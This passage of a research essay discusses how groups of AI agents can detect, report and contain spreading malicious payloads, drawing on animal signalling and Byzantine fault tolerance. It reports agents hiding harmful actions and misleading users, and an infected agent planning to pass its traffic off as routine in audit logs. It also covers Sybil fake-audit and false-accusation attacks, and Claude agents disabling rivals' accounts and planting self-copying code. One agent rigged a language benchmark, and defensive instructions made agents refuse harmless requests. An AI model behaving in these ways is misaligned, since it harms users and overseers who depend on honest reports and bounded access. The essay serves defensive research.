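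When agents carried out the harmful action, their replies also met the requirements for hiding it in 24% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5, 37% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 42% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. So some models usually failed to hide the attack completely, even with skilled attackers trying to keep them quiet. But failing to hide an attack isn't the same as reporting it, because a reply could fail by containing a stray clue or by not meeting another requirement, such as the requirement to mislead the user about what the agent had done.

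The conditions behind these rates favoured the attackers, who could see the whole conversation before writing their attack. The organisers had also asked companies to switch off their additional filters. Newer models may behave differently. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat an agent's ordinary reply as its self-report, because the reply is what the user sees and so what an attacker most wants to control. The log of the agent's tool calls would still show the harmful action, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that such logs are usually too long and complex for people to inspect.

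### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way for models to admit faults separately from their answers. The model first answers the user as normal. A system message then asks for a confession, which must list the instructions and limits that applied to the answer, judge whether the answer met each one, and mention anything uncertain.

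During training, the model earns a reward for an answer that is correct, helpful, safe and so on. A separate model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a test therefore gets a higher confession score if it admits cheating than if it denies it. The aim is to remove the usual incentive to hide a fault.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it in situations designed to make it cheat, break instructions, make up facts or scheme. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure appears to be a share of all the tests, including those in which the model behaved well. If so, the model failed to confess about 9% of its misbehavior if it misbehaved in half the tests, or 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

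Another experiment tested whether confessions could stay honest while the answers got worse. OpenAI used a weak model to score both, and the model being trained learned to fool it with its answers. For example, when a user asked for sentences of 12 and 18 words, the trained model wrote those numbers after sentences of other lengths. Yet its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all such failures. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that will convince a judge.

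Confessions seem better at getting an agent to report faults it knows about than at revealing faults it hasn't recognised. OpenAI found that nearly all the faults that confessions missed involved ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. The agents that adopted the cryptocurrency advert as a tradition would be a similar case. OpenAI describes the work as a small proof of concept and notes that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it.

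It is also unclear whether a model trained to admit known faults will admit unknown ones. The judge can reward an admission only if it can tell that the admission is accurate, so the model learns nothing useful from a fault that neither of them recognises. A model also learns little about honesty from examples in which it would have told the truth anyway. OpenAI's tests pushed the model to misbehave in its answers but were not designed to make it lie in its confessions, and GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without the extra training. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more thorough reports rather than greater honesty.

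Some evidence points the other way. The test situations differed from those in training, and in the experiment with the weak judge, the model discovered its method of cheating on its own. *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior* (2026) also reports that agents trained to flag their own covert misbehaviour can do so in situations outside their training.

A payload would be a harder test because it can contain an order to deny everything. To find out whether agents still confess, researchers could infect them with such a payload and compare models with and without the training. They would also need to put the payload in an identity file. The request for a confession has authority because it is a system message, but an identity file also enters the system prompt, so the model might give the payload's order equal weight.

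### Reports that never arrive

An honest report is useless if the attacker can block or change it. There is less evidence for this failure, but some infected agents in *Mind Viruses* made plans that would have caused it. One Gemini agent that had adopted AI supremacy wrote in its memory file that the group's messages would pass as trusted system traffic and that the increase in traffic would appear in the audit logs as routine maintenance. The note doesn't prove that the agent altered any logs, but it suggests that agents should not be able to edit the records operators use to check on them.

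In another run, an agent that had adopted a belief in Chinese supremacy told others to isolate a colleague that had not replied, and to ignore or overwrite anything the colleague sent unless it accepted the new belief. If that colleague had tried to warn the group, the others could have ignored or overwritten its warning. A sub-agent that can report only to its parent has the same problem when the parent is compromised.

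The attacker might also impersonate the person asking for the report. An agent that has learned to be completely open when asked to confess might then reveal private data to the attacker. The software that runs the agent therefore has to verify where the request comes from, because the model cannot reliably do so from the text.

### What a sound self-report would need

The report needs its own channel, separate from the agent's replies and its messages to colleagues. Software outside the model could send the agent's answers straight to the operator or, on an open platform, to the agent's principal. The agent should be able to add a report but not read, change or delete earlier ones. Other agents should have no access to the channel. This would stop a compromised colleague from intercepting the report, but the report could still be false.

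The operator can get better self-reports by asking an agent about facts that software can check. Alice's assistant, for example, might not detect that the instruction it stored was malicious, but it could still list which instructions it had saved that day, where each one came from and which documents it had put them in. Those answers would point to the infected report and to the handoff document that Bob's assistant read. The operator's software could compare the answers with the log of tool calls, and a mismatch would be a reason for quarantine even if nobody yet knew the cause.

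The operator should also check for compromise outside the contaminated context. They could pause the agent, copy its files and recent messages, and give them to a fresh copy of the model to examine. The software would not load the identity file as the fresh copy's own, so a payload in that file would probably have less authority. This has not been tested, but agents in *Mind Viruses* ignored payloads in ordinary files more often than those in identity files. Using a different model as the examiner could help further.

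The payload could compromise the fresh copy too, so that copy should have no tools, no memory and no way to message other agents. It should answer only in a fixed format, for example by marking suspicious passages. The report is then partly an inspection, not just a self-report. The paused agent may know things that were never recorded in its files or messages, so it makes sense to question it as well and compare the two answers.

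An agent's final reply or confession usually comes after it has acted. If the agent has already sent messages, its report helps trace the outbreak but comes too late to prevent any infections those messages caused. The platform could instead ask the agent a few questions before releasing its messages, but this would take an extra model call each time. Asking only when an agent has changed its identity file or stored an instruction from outside would take fewer calls.

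Finally, an agent should not be penalized for reporting. In OpenAI's training, an admission cannot lower the reward for the answer. While agents are in use, the operator can follow the same principle by restoring a clean copy, returning the task to the agent and not counting the report against it when deciding which agents to keep. Reporting will always cause some delay, because the operator still has to quarantine an agent that reports a payload. But if the only response to a report is to delete the agent, a payload could cite the agent's survival as a reason not to report.

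## Whether alarms and accusations can be trusted

Unlike a self-report, an accusation can get another agent quarantined. An attacker could use this to remove healthy agents, perhaps starting with those that watch for attacks. Ignoring every accusation would prevent this, but the group would also miss true warnings. Biologists have long studied the similar question of why animals respond to one another's signals when some of them would gain by lying.

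### What keeps a signal honest

A sender has no reason to lie if it wants the same outcome as the receiver. Sick ant pupae that signal their infection come close to this case. Where interests conflict, something else has to deter lying. Amotz Zahavi proposed that a signal can do this if it burdens its sender, an idea known as the handicap principle, and Alan Grafen later published a mathematical model that seemed to confirm it. *How online misinformation works* (2025) gives the usual example of a peacock's huge tail, which takes energy to maintain and makes him easier prey, so only a fit peacock can survive with one.

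Other signals take little effort to produce but are hard to fake. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) mentions stripes that make an animal's body size easier to judge, which presumably don't help a small animal look large.

Punishment can also keep signals honest when they are easy to produce. A male sparrow's black bib indicates how well he fights and takes little energy to grow, but other birds attack males whose bibs exaggerate their ability. *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* describes a test on cooperative fish that signal with a facial stripe. Fish whose stripe the researchers had darkened received 2.6 times as much aggression as controls, and fish whose stripe they had lightened received 1.5 times as much. The altered fish had not chosen to cheat, so punishment can also fall on an innocent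 sender. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* uses a model based on research into social insects and finds that punishment alone can make signals reliable if it is harsh enough, but that deception persists if it is milder.

### The Sir Philip Sidney game

John Maynard Smith modelled the argument about costly signals as a simple game, known as the Philip Sidney game. A parent has some water and a child that is either needy or healthy, and only the child knows which. The child can send a signal that lowers its own chance of survival, and the parent decides whether to hand over the water. Because they are related, each values the other's gains and losses half as much as its own.

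*An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) gives the general conditions for honesty. The illustrative numbers below meet those conditions. The parent loses 0.2 by giving the water away.

| | Needy child | Healthy child |
|---|---|---|
| What the child gains from the water | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Half of the parent's loss, which the child also counts | 0.1 | 0.1 |
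| The most the child would pay for the water | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| What the parent gains by giving (half the child's gain, minus 0.2) | 0.2 | −0.05 |

A parent wants to give water only to a needy child, but a healthy child wants it too. If signalling reduces a child's payoff by less than 0.2, a healthy child does better by lying. If it reduces the payoff by more than 0.7, even a needy child stays silent. Between these values, only needy children signal, so the parent can believe them. The reduction is the same for both children, and the signal works because the needy child has more to gain.

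A signal can carry some information even when the penalty for sending it is too small to ensure honesty. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 and one child in ten is needy. At equilibrium, healthy children signal 44% of the time and parents respond to half of all signals. A signal then raises the chance that the child is needy from 10% to 20%. Kane and Zollman simulated evolution in a thousand random games of each kind, and this partly honest outcome evolved much more often than the fully honest one. Alarms among agents may well be similarly reliable, with most false but each still worth a quick check.

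Honest signalling can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose half the children are needy and signalling lowers a child's own payoff by just over 0.2. If parent and child each count half of the other's payoff as well as their own, the child averages about 1.2 and the parent about 1.28. If the parent gave water every time and no child signalled, the child would average 1.4 and the parent 1.3. In *Maynard Smith revisited* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2025), learning programs played the game. The sender's most common strategy was never to signal, and when the parent valued the child enough, its most common strategy was to give the resource anyway. An operator could likewise check every agent on a schedule without waiting for an alarm, which makes sense if checks use few resources.

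### Trade-offs instead of costs

The handicap principle implies that signals must be costly for honest senders. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) reject this in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*. They derived a general formula for the costs that make honesty stable and found that the costs to honest senders don't affect stability. An honest signal can cost nothing, or even benefit the sender regardless of the response. It stays honest if senders would lose more than they gain by deviating from the truth. In their view, Grafen's model produced costly signals only because of extra assumptions, such as that signals cost the lowest-quality senders nothing and that stronger signals always cost more.

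Lachmann and colleagues had already given a simple example. Suppose animals lose nothing by signaling any quality up to their true one but die if they claim more. All of them will then tell the truth, and none will lose anything. Results of this kind show that honesty can last once it exists, but not whether it would arise.

Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested the idea on 196 students, who played a signalling game for money. When the extra cost of the stronger signal was much higher for low-quality senders than for high-quality ones, 71% of signals were honest, compared with 49% when the two signals cost the same. Honesty stayed between 57% and 60% whether honest senders paid for the signal, got it free or received money for sending it. Receivers benefited only modestly, making the right decision 58% of the time even under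 the best arrangement. *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026) reports a compatible result from a model of evolving cooperation, in which a signal's net benefit was a better predictor than its cost of how common the signal became.

An operator of AI agents therefore gains little by charging for every alarm. The charge would deter honest agents, whose principals would have to pay it, and might hardly deter a determined attacker. False alarms need to cost more than true ones, which is possible only if someone can check whether an alarm is true.

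### Which lies help an attacker

A compromised agent has an obvious reason to say "I am clean", because saying so helps it stay in the group. Healthy agents say the same thing, and either kind can say it easily, so the statement carries almost no information. An operator can instead use a check that is harder to fake, such as having software outside the agent compare its identity file with the approved version. A match would show that this file is intact, but a payload might still be in a task list or a shared document.

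The statement "I am compromised" is much more believable. If a healthy agent says it because an attacker told it to, the agent is now following an attacker's instructions, so the statement is true. The report can still be false if someone deceives the agent about its own files or forges a message in its name. An attacker might do this to take a monitoring agent out of service, keep the operator's staff busy, or have the agent restored from a template that already contains a payload. The details of a self-report deserve more suspicion than the report itself, because a compromised agent could truthfully admit its condition and still name an innocent agent as the source.

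An attacker has the most to gain from falsely claiming that another agent is compromised. A false accusation can remove a guard or a competitor, and repeated false accusations can lead the group to ignore true ones. On an open platform, the agents work for different people, so shared interest offers little protection against false accusations.

Punishing false accusers could help if it distinguishes between lies and mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that an accuser has to stake 15 points of its reputation, which it loses if a check finds nothing. If checks confirm 80% of honest accusations and 5% of malicious ones, an honest accuser loses 3 points on average and a liar just over 14. An attacker who values the target's brief removal at 10 points would do better not to lie, while an honest agent would still speak up whenever it thought the warning was worth more than 3 points. The scheme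 is weaker against an attacker who speaks through a compromised agent, because they stake that agent's reputation instead of their own.

### A planted accusation and a fake audit

Microsoft tested an attack based on a false accusation on its internal platform. The attacker manipulated one agent into posting on the public forum that another was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to upvote the post and comment on it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 comments by the agent that posted it. Other agents invented supporting evidence, such as a claim that the accused agent had been "probing for access permissions".

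The platform had a reputation system in which agents voted on one another's posts, and agents with low scores lost access to some tools. In this case, the votes went against an agent that was right to doubt the accusation. It called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes. The attacker had posted nothing, so they had no score to lose, and nothing in the thread could be traced to them. The first poster's principal had neither written nor approved the accusation.

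The number of accusers was very misleading because all their accusations came from one source. Suppose 1% of agents are compromised and an accusation is ten times as likely against a compromised agent as against a healthy one. One accusation raises the probability that the accused agent is compromised from 1% to about 9%. Two accusations from agents that made separate observations raise it to 50%, and three raise it to 91%. If 41 other agents repeat the first accusation, it stays at 9%. Invented details make a repeated accusation look like a new observation.

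Microsoft's other test used Sybil identities, which are accounts that one party controls and presents as independent participants. The attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names. Each wrote to the victim about the same fictitious audit, in different words and at slightly different times. Each also named the other two as colleagues who could confirm the audit, so a victim that checked with them was asking agents the attacker controlled.

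One victim received all three messages within eight seconds. It replied with the names of five agents it had been messaging, a summary of each conversation, and the times and message counts. Another worked through a checklist and disclosed its past interactions. A third ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own system prompt, so a fake security procedure can plant a payload as well as extract data. Some agents refused, and one said that "a chorus is not a credential". Microsoft writes that many agents complied but gives no rate for either test, so the results show that these attacks can work, but not how often.

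The victims' caution made the deception possible, because they asked for confirmation but accepted the attacker's choice of whom to ask.

### Forged trails in a simulated colony

Insects face forged signals too. *Hacking the Colony* (Aswale, López and colleagues, 2022) describes slave-making ants that release a chemical their victims mistake for an alarm. The victims panic and scatter, and the attackers enter the nest and steal the pupae.

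The study is about robot swarms that coordinate as ants do, by leaving trails. In the simulation, 1,024 ants searched for food, and those that found some laid a trail of food pheromone on the way home for others to follow. A few of the ants were "detractors", which laid the same pheromone where there was no food. The detractors renewed their pheromone whenever they passed through the nest, and in time the false trails surrounded it and trapped the other ants there.

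With 32 detractors, about 3% of the colony, only 13% of the honest ants ever brought food home. The average fell from 21.7 pieces of food per ant to 0.14. When the false trails never evaporated, four detractors reduced the colony's food collection to 5% of normal.

As a defence, Aswale and colleagues gave honest ants a second, cautionary pheromone. Ants laid more of this pheromone the longer they followed a food trail without finding food, and they ignored a trail wherever the warning was stronger than the food scent. At the best settings, over 96% of the ants found food at least once, and they collected more than eight pieces each against the 32 detractors, a large recovery but still well under half of normal. With poorly chosen settings, ants also doubted real trails and collected only one to five pieces.

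The defence failed when half the colony were detractors and the false trails never evaporated. Ants then collected 0.35 pieces each. The warnings evaporated in this test, so the failure may be due as much to the warnings fading sooner than the false trails as to the number of detractors. Something similar could happen among AI agents if a false claim stays in a shared document while the correction scrolls out of sight on a forum.

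The detractors in these simulations never laid the cautionary pheromone. If they could, they might mark real food trails as false, much as Microsoft's attacker turned a warning against a healthy agent. The simulations therefore tested only honest warnings, and how to keep warnings honest remains an open question. Usefully, each ant based its warnings on its own failed search and did not repeat warnings it had come across.

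### Expulsion by vote

A group could vote on whether to expel an accused agent, so that no single accuser decides. But compromised members might tell different colleagues different things, and the healthy members could then disagree about the result. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) presents this difficulty as a story about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors.

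Suppose a coordinator tells two other agents, A and B, whether to isolate a suspect, and one of the three may be faulty. A hears "isolate" from the coordinator, but B reports that the coordinator said "keep". Either B is lying or the coordinator gave two different orders, and A cannot tell which. With unsigned messages, no procedure solves this problem for three agents.

In a group of four, the healthy members can agree on whether to isolate a suspect even if one member is faulty. The coordinator sends its order to A, B and C, each of them passes on what it received to the other two, and each follows the majority of the three versions it now has. If the coordinator orders "isolate" and C is faulty, A receives "isolate" from the coordinator and B but a false "keep" from C, so A isolates the suspect, and so does B. If the coordinator is faulty and sends "isolate" to A and B but "keep" to C,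 all three healthy agents have the same three versions and isolate the suspect. For a vote, the group repeats the procedure with each member's ballot, so that all healthy members count the same ballots.

Lamport and colleagues prove that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement despite f faulty ones. A group of 100, for example, can tolerate 33. Signatures that nobody can forge remove this limit, because members can show one another any contradictory orders they received.

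The procedure makes healthy members act alike, and a few traitors can change a majority vote only if the healthy members are almost evenly divided. However, it does not help when healthy members believe something false. Even if the 42 agents in Microsoft's test had followed the procedure perfectly, they might well have expelled an innocent agent.

#### Too many faulty members

The 3f + 1 rule also requires a limit on the number of faulty members, which an attacker can exceed by registering false accounts, known as Sybil identities. Nine healthy agents can tolerate four faulty ones, because the group then has the 13 members the rule requires (3 × 4 + 1). If an attacker registers a fifth faulty account, the group has 14 members but needs 16. Even with 99 healthy agents, 50 false accounts are enough to exceed the limit. Signatures don't prevent this, because every false account can have its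 own valid key, and with enough accounts the attacker wins the vote. On Microsoft's platform, the attacker needed only standard registration.

Agents that run the same model share its weaknesses, so they present a similar problem even without false accounts. Suppose each of ten agents has a 10% chance of being compromised. If the chances are independent, more than three are compromised about 1.3% of the time. If one payload works on either all of them or none, all ten are compromised 10% of the time. Enlarging the group makes it even less likely that independent failures will compromise more than 30% of the agents, but it doesn't change the 10% chance that a shared weakness will compromise them all.

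Unlike a loyal general, who remains loyal after receiving a lie, a language model agent can become compromised by reading the discussion before the vote. The number of faulty members could then rise while the group is still deciding. One precaution would be to exclude free text and have agents submit votes in a fixed format that software counts.

### Rules for acting on an alarm

The operator should count the independent pieces of evidence behind an accusation rather than the number of accusers. Software could require each accuser to point to a record of what it observed, such as a message it received, and treat accusations based on the same record as one. Microsoft recommends checks like these, along with measures against Sybil identities, but has not tested them. Limiting each principal to one vote would make false accounts harder to use, as long as the platform verifies who the principals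 are. The closest test is probably by Darabi and colleagues, who had agents swap trust ratings, but it included only one malicious agent, so no accomplice could falsely vouch for it.

An agent that wants to verify a request should choose for itself whom to ask. For a supposed audit, it could contact the operator through an address it already had. This would have defeated the circular confirmation in Microsoft's test, though the case study did not include such a check.

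Quarantine should be easy to reverse so that an operator can act on weak evidence. Suppose a compromised agent does 10 units of damage if nobody stops it, wiping a healthy agent by mistake does 20, and holding a healthy agent's messages for five minutes does 0.5. Wiping an agent then makes sense only if it is more than 67% likely to be compromised, but holding its messages makes sense above about 5%. In the earlier example, one accusation (a 9% chance of compromise) would justify a hold, but a wipe would require three independent accusations (91%). Shi and colleagues got good results from a reversible measure, holding individual messages for checking, but the holds were triggered by a detector, not an accusation.

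Even a short hold can be abused. If each account can raise one alarm an hour and each alarm leads to a five-minute hold, 12 accounts can silence an agent permanently by taking turns. Once a check has cleared an agent, the platform should ignore further accusations that contain no new evidence. Alarms should also expire, as the ants' warnings did, but claims that might be false should expire no later than the alarms do. Aswale and colleagues tested fading warnings only in simulation and only against attackers who could not forge them.

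The fish and the student experiment support penalizing false accusations, but the individuals in both cases bore the consequences themselves. A fair test would repeat the smear campaign on two copies of a platform, only one of which requires accusers to stake their reputation and show evidence. The test would also need some true accusations, because a rule that silences every accuser would pass a test containing only false ones.

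## What collective defence costs

Even alarms raised in good faith mostly flag healthy agents when few agents are compromised. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents are compromised, and a detector catches 95% of compromised agents but also flags 5% of healthy ones. On average, it flags 9.5 compromised agents and 49.5 healthy ones, so only 16% of the 59 flagged agents are compromised. An operator who isolated all 59 would stop most of the outbreak but also interrupt the work of about 50 healthy agents.

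The same alarm means much more once an outbreak has spread.

| Compromised agents among 1,000 | Compromised agents flagged | Healthy agents flagged | Chance that a flagged agent is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 50 | 2% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |

A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. With 10 compromised agents and two equally accurate checks, about nine compromised agents and 2.5 healthy ones fail both, so an agent that fails both is 78% likely to be compromised. If the operator acts only on agents that fail both, it misses about one compromised agent in ten instead of one in twenty. Two detectors that read the same messages will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second would add much less.

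### When isolating a suspect is worth it

Let p be the probability that an agent is compromised, L the cost of isolating a healthy agent, and H the cost of leaving a compromised one in place. Isolating the agent is a mistake only if it is healthy, so the average cost of isolating is (1 − p) × L. Leaving it alone is a mistake only if it is compromised, so the average cost of that is p × H. Isolating is the better choice when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × L, which rearranges to

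p > L / (L + H)

This rule gives the earlier thresholds of 67% for wiping an agent and 5% for holding its messages. At 16%, isolation makes sense only if H is more than about five times L. The operator in the example could therefore briefly hold the messages of all 59 agents, but shouldn't wipe the agents.

H must include the damage done by every agent that the compromised one infects, directly or through others. In the earlier examples, an average outbreak reached two agents when R was 0.5 and ten when R was 0.9. Using the earlier figures of 10 units of damage per compromised agent and 20 for wiping a healthy one, H is 20 in the first case and 100 in the second, so the threshold for wiping falls from 50% to 17%. An operator should therefore act on weaker evidence when a payload is more infectious. These thresholds apply if the agent is isolated before it infects any others. Later isolation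 prevents less damage, so the threshold is higher.

The rule also treats each agent separately. Isolating 50 healthy agents could do far more than 50 times the harm of isolating one, because other agents can cover for one missing agent but perhaps not for 50.

### How insects set the threshold

Social insects face a similar decision when another insect tries to enter the nest. They recognise nestmates mainly by smell, but some strangers smell much like nestmates. The biologist Kern Reeve's 1989 acceptance-threshold model describes how an insect should decide. The insect compares the newcomer's smell with a template and lets the newcomer in if the difference is small enough. Tightening the threshold keeps out more strangers but also turns away more nestmates.

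Scharf and colleagues (2020), in *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models*, explain that the best threshold depends on how often the insect meets each kind of newcomer and on the consequences of accepting or rejecting them. The isolation rule contains the same quantities. In terms of evidence, an operator should isolate an agent if its behaviour is more than

(L / H) × (number of healthy agents / number of compromised agents)

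times as likely to come from a compromised agent as from a healthy one. If the two errors are equally costly and 1% of agents are compromised, the behaviour has to be 99 times as likely. The detector in the example falls far short, because its alarm is only 19 times as likely for a compromised agent (95% against 5%). That would be enough once more than 5% of agents were compromised.

*Postural analysis reveals persistent changes in paper wasp foundress behavioral state* cites several studies in which social insects that had met more intruders became more exclusive and attacked more of their own nestmates. An operator who makes a detector more sensitive after an attack should likewise expect more false positives, because moving a threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. But the same paper mentions carpenter ants that became better at both accepting nestmates and rejecting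 strangers after smelling an alarm chemical, which shows that better recognition can reduce both kinds of error.

#### Healthy brood and hygienic bees

Honeybee workers open sealed cells and remove dead or diseased brood. Only about one colony in ten does this thoroughly, and some biologists suspected that this was because hygienic workers might also throw out healthy brood. Bigio, Al Toufailia and Ratnieks (2014) tested this in *Honey bee hygienic behaviour does not incur a cost* by measuring how much freeze-killed and untreated brood workers removed in ten colonies. The colonies removed 20% to 100% of the dead brood and 2% to 44% of the untreated brood, but the two rates were not correlated at any age of brood.

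So the more hygienic colonies did not seem to produce more false positives. The evidence is limited, since a sample of ten colonies can reveal only a fairly strong correlation. The result fits with *Hygienic behaviour in Brazilian stingless bees* (Al Toufailia, Alves and colleagues, 2016), in which workers of three stingless bee species removed 62 to 99% of freeze-killed brood within two days, compared with about 46% in honeybees not bred for hygiene. Some species can apparently sustain thorough hygiene.

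A colony loses more through hygiene when the brood it removes is still alive. Some honeybees remove pupae infested with varroa, a parasitic mite. *Phenotypic and Genetic Analyses of the Varroa Sensitive Hygienic Trait* found that bees removed a larger share of the brood when more of it was infested. It suggests that they wait until the infestation would harm the colony more than losing the brood would, which is much like the isolation rule.

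According to *Mite non‐reproduction is not a consequence of the brood removal behavior*, most mites survive when bees remove an infested pupa, and they then enter another cell. The colony still benefits, because each mite can reproduce only a few times and has wasted one attempt. A payload in a shared document has no such limit, so isolating the agents that read it achieves little while the document stays in circulation.

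### What suspicion does to cooperation

Isolation affects only the agents that a detector flags, whereas a general warning affects every agent and may lead healthy ones to refuse reasonable requests from one another. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*.

Researchers simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. A manager called Atlas assigned work to six specialists, whose jobs included searching the literature, analysing data and operating a robot. Atlas first received an ordinary research task. After the agents had processed two messages, the researchers sent one of 12 malicious messages to a randomly chosen specialist other than the robot's operator, which would probably have obeyed without involving any other agent. The attack succeeded if an agent ran code that made the robot carry out a dangerous procedure. Agents usually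 passed the message on in their own words, so many versions of it circulated.

The researchers tested four defences, each applied to all seven agents:

- The passive instruction, added to the system prompt, told agents to watch for attempts to manipulate them and to respond by their normal rules.
- The active instruction also told them to warn other agents.
- The passive memory was a false record, placed at the start of the agent's history, in which it had received a suspicious order and ignored it.
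- The active memory was similar, except that the agent had also warned a colleague.

Peigné and colleagues call the false memories "vaccines". The orders in them were unrelated to the real attack. One was to send the laboratory's microscopes to an outside address.

Each condition had 180 runs, 36 with each of five OpenAI models. To measure cooperation, the researchers gave 30 agents with realistic message histories six unusual but harmless instructions.

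| Defence | Successful attacks in 180 runs | Unusual but harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 (23%) | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 23 (13%) | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 22 (12%) | 60.7% |
| Passive memory | 30 (17%) | 87.5% |
| Active memory | 18 (10%) | 87.6% |

The defences also reduced the number of messages that compromised agents sent, by up to 2.8 with GPT-4-turbo and the passive instruction.

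Unlike the memories, the defensive instructions made agents much less cooperative. The difference was greatest for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. No attack on it succeeded with either instruction or with the passive memory. It followed 92% of the harmless instructions both without a defence and with the passive memory, but only 26% with the passive defensive instruction and 17% with the active one. A plausible reason is that a memory gives the agent an example of a dangerous order, whereas a general warning casts doubt on anything unusual.

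Peigné and colleagues recommend the active memory as the most reliable defence. It stopped attacks in only four or five more runs out of 180 than the instructions did, which could easily be chance, so its effect on cooperation is the better reason to prefer it. Not every defence helped every model. With GPT-3.5, successful attacks rose from five in 36 runs to ten with the passive instruction and 12 with the active one.

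Whether a warning is worthwhile depends on how rare attacks are. On average, the active instruction prevented about 11 successes per 100 attacks and caused about 26 more refusals per 100 harmless requests. If a group received 1,000 unusual requests for every attack, it would refuse about 2,400 extra harmless requests for each successful attack it prevented. That might be acceptable in a real chemistry laboratory, but hardly in an office where the worst outcome is an embarrassing email.

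These numbers come from 2023 and 2024 models, and from simple attacks that nobody had adapted to the defences. The cooperation test measured whether single agents obeyed odd instructions, not whether the team finished its work. Some of the refusals may have been sensible, since an agent that makes a strange request should perhaps explain why. False memories could also mislead an operator tracing an outbreak, which the study did not measure. An agent that has to list the suspicious orders it has received would include the false one, so the operator would need to know about the implant.

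#### Trust in newer models

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tests newer Claude models for both excessive trust and excessive doubt. In one experiment, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so its lies would eventually contradict an honest scout's report, but nobody told the agent that a scout might lie. Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, stayed at about 85% accuracy as the rate of lying increased, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

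The other experiment rewarded agents for listening to a lone dissenter. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts everyone knew favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one member. Across 400 trials per model, Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so only 17 to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

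Anthropic concludes that making agents more or less trusting would improve one result and worsen the other. Mythos 5 did best on both, so its advantage must come from better judgment about whom to believe, much like the carpenter ants' greater accuracy. The experiments did not add warnings or false memories, so they do not show whether Mythos 5 would lose as much cooperation as GPT-4o did.

### Claude agents that took one another for attackers

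Agents can also harm one another in self-defence when nobody has attacked them. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of the same Claude model each had to translate a Python program, stored on a machine they could all reach, into a different language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous behaviour in the company's models, ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model.

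All the models soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose, and they retaliated. Agents disabled one another's accounts and ran scripts that kept finding and shutting down their rivals' programs. They also planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work, and some of the code they used could copy itself. The agents were right that something was interfering with their work, but wrong at first to think it was deliberate. Once one of them retaliated, the others were under deliberate attack.

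How the conflict ended depended on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended when one agent locked the others out or did not end at all. In the truces, agents worked out that their colleagues had conflicting instructions, removed their malicious code and asked a person to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent admitted, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon" (a hidden background program).

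The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before making peace. A truce also did not always serve the agents' principals. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test which language ran fastest and keep the winner. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers then abandoned what their users had asked for, though those users had not agreed to the contest.

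#### The comparison with autoimmune disease

The agents' conflict resembles an autoimmune disease, in which the immune system attacks the body's own healthy cells. The defence caused the damage, with no outside attacker. The damage provoked more defensive responses, as happens in some autoimmune diseases.

Unlike the cells of a body, which share an interest in its survival, these agents had tasks that could not all succeed, and each defended its own task rather than the group. Better recognition would have stopped them from treating colleagues as enemies, but someone would still have had to choose a language. The agents could also apologise, restore an account or ask a person for help, which cells cannot do.

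Ants provide a closer parallel to the mistaken identity. *Distributed nestmate recognition in ants* describes an experiment in which researchers added compounds to some ants' surface chemicals, and untreated nestmates attacked them. The treated ants were less aggressive towards the untreated ones, probably because they had become used to both smells while living together. The Claude agents likewise met unfamiliar activity on a machine they had expected to have to themselves. A list of who else was working there, and on what, might have prevented much of the conflict, though Anthropic's report includes no test of this.

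Honeybees reduce such mistakes by restricting who can reject a newcomer, and where. According to *The cuticular hydrocarbon profiles of honey bee workers*, guards at the entrance turned away day-old bees from another colony, yet colonies readily accept such bees when researchers place them directly inside the hive. The paper argues that bees inside the hive do not reject newcomers. An operator could similarly allow only a few monitors to disable accounts. At least one agent in Anthropic's test had full administrator rights on the shared machine, so it could have removed its rivals' access. Without such rights, the agents might still have quarrelled, but they could have done much less damage.

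### Who does the checking

Checking a suspicious message protects every agent the message might reach, but only the agent that checks it spends the time and computing. Suppose a check costs $1 and prevents an average of $0.20 of damage to each of ten agents, including the one that checks. The group avoids $2 of damage for $1, but an agent that counts only its own share would spend $1 to save $0.20, so it will not check. On an open platform where each principal pays for their own agent, too few agents will probably check unless the platform requires checks or pays for them.

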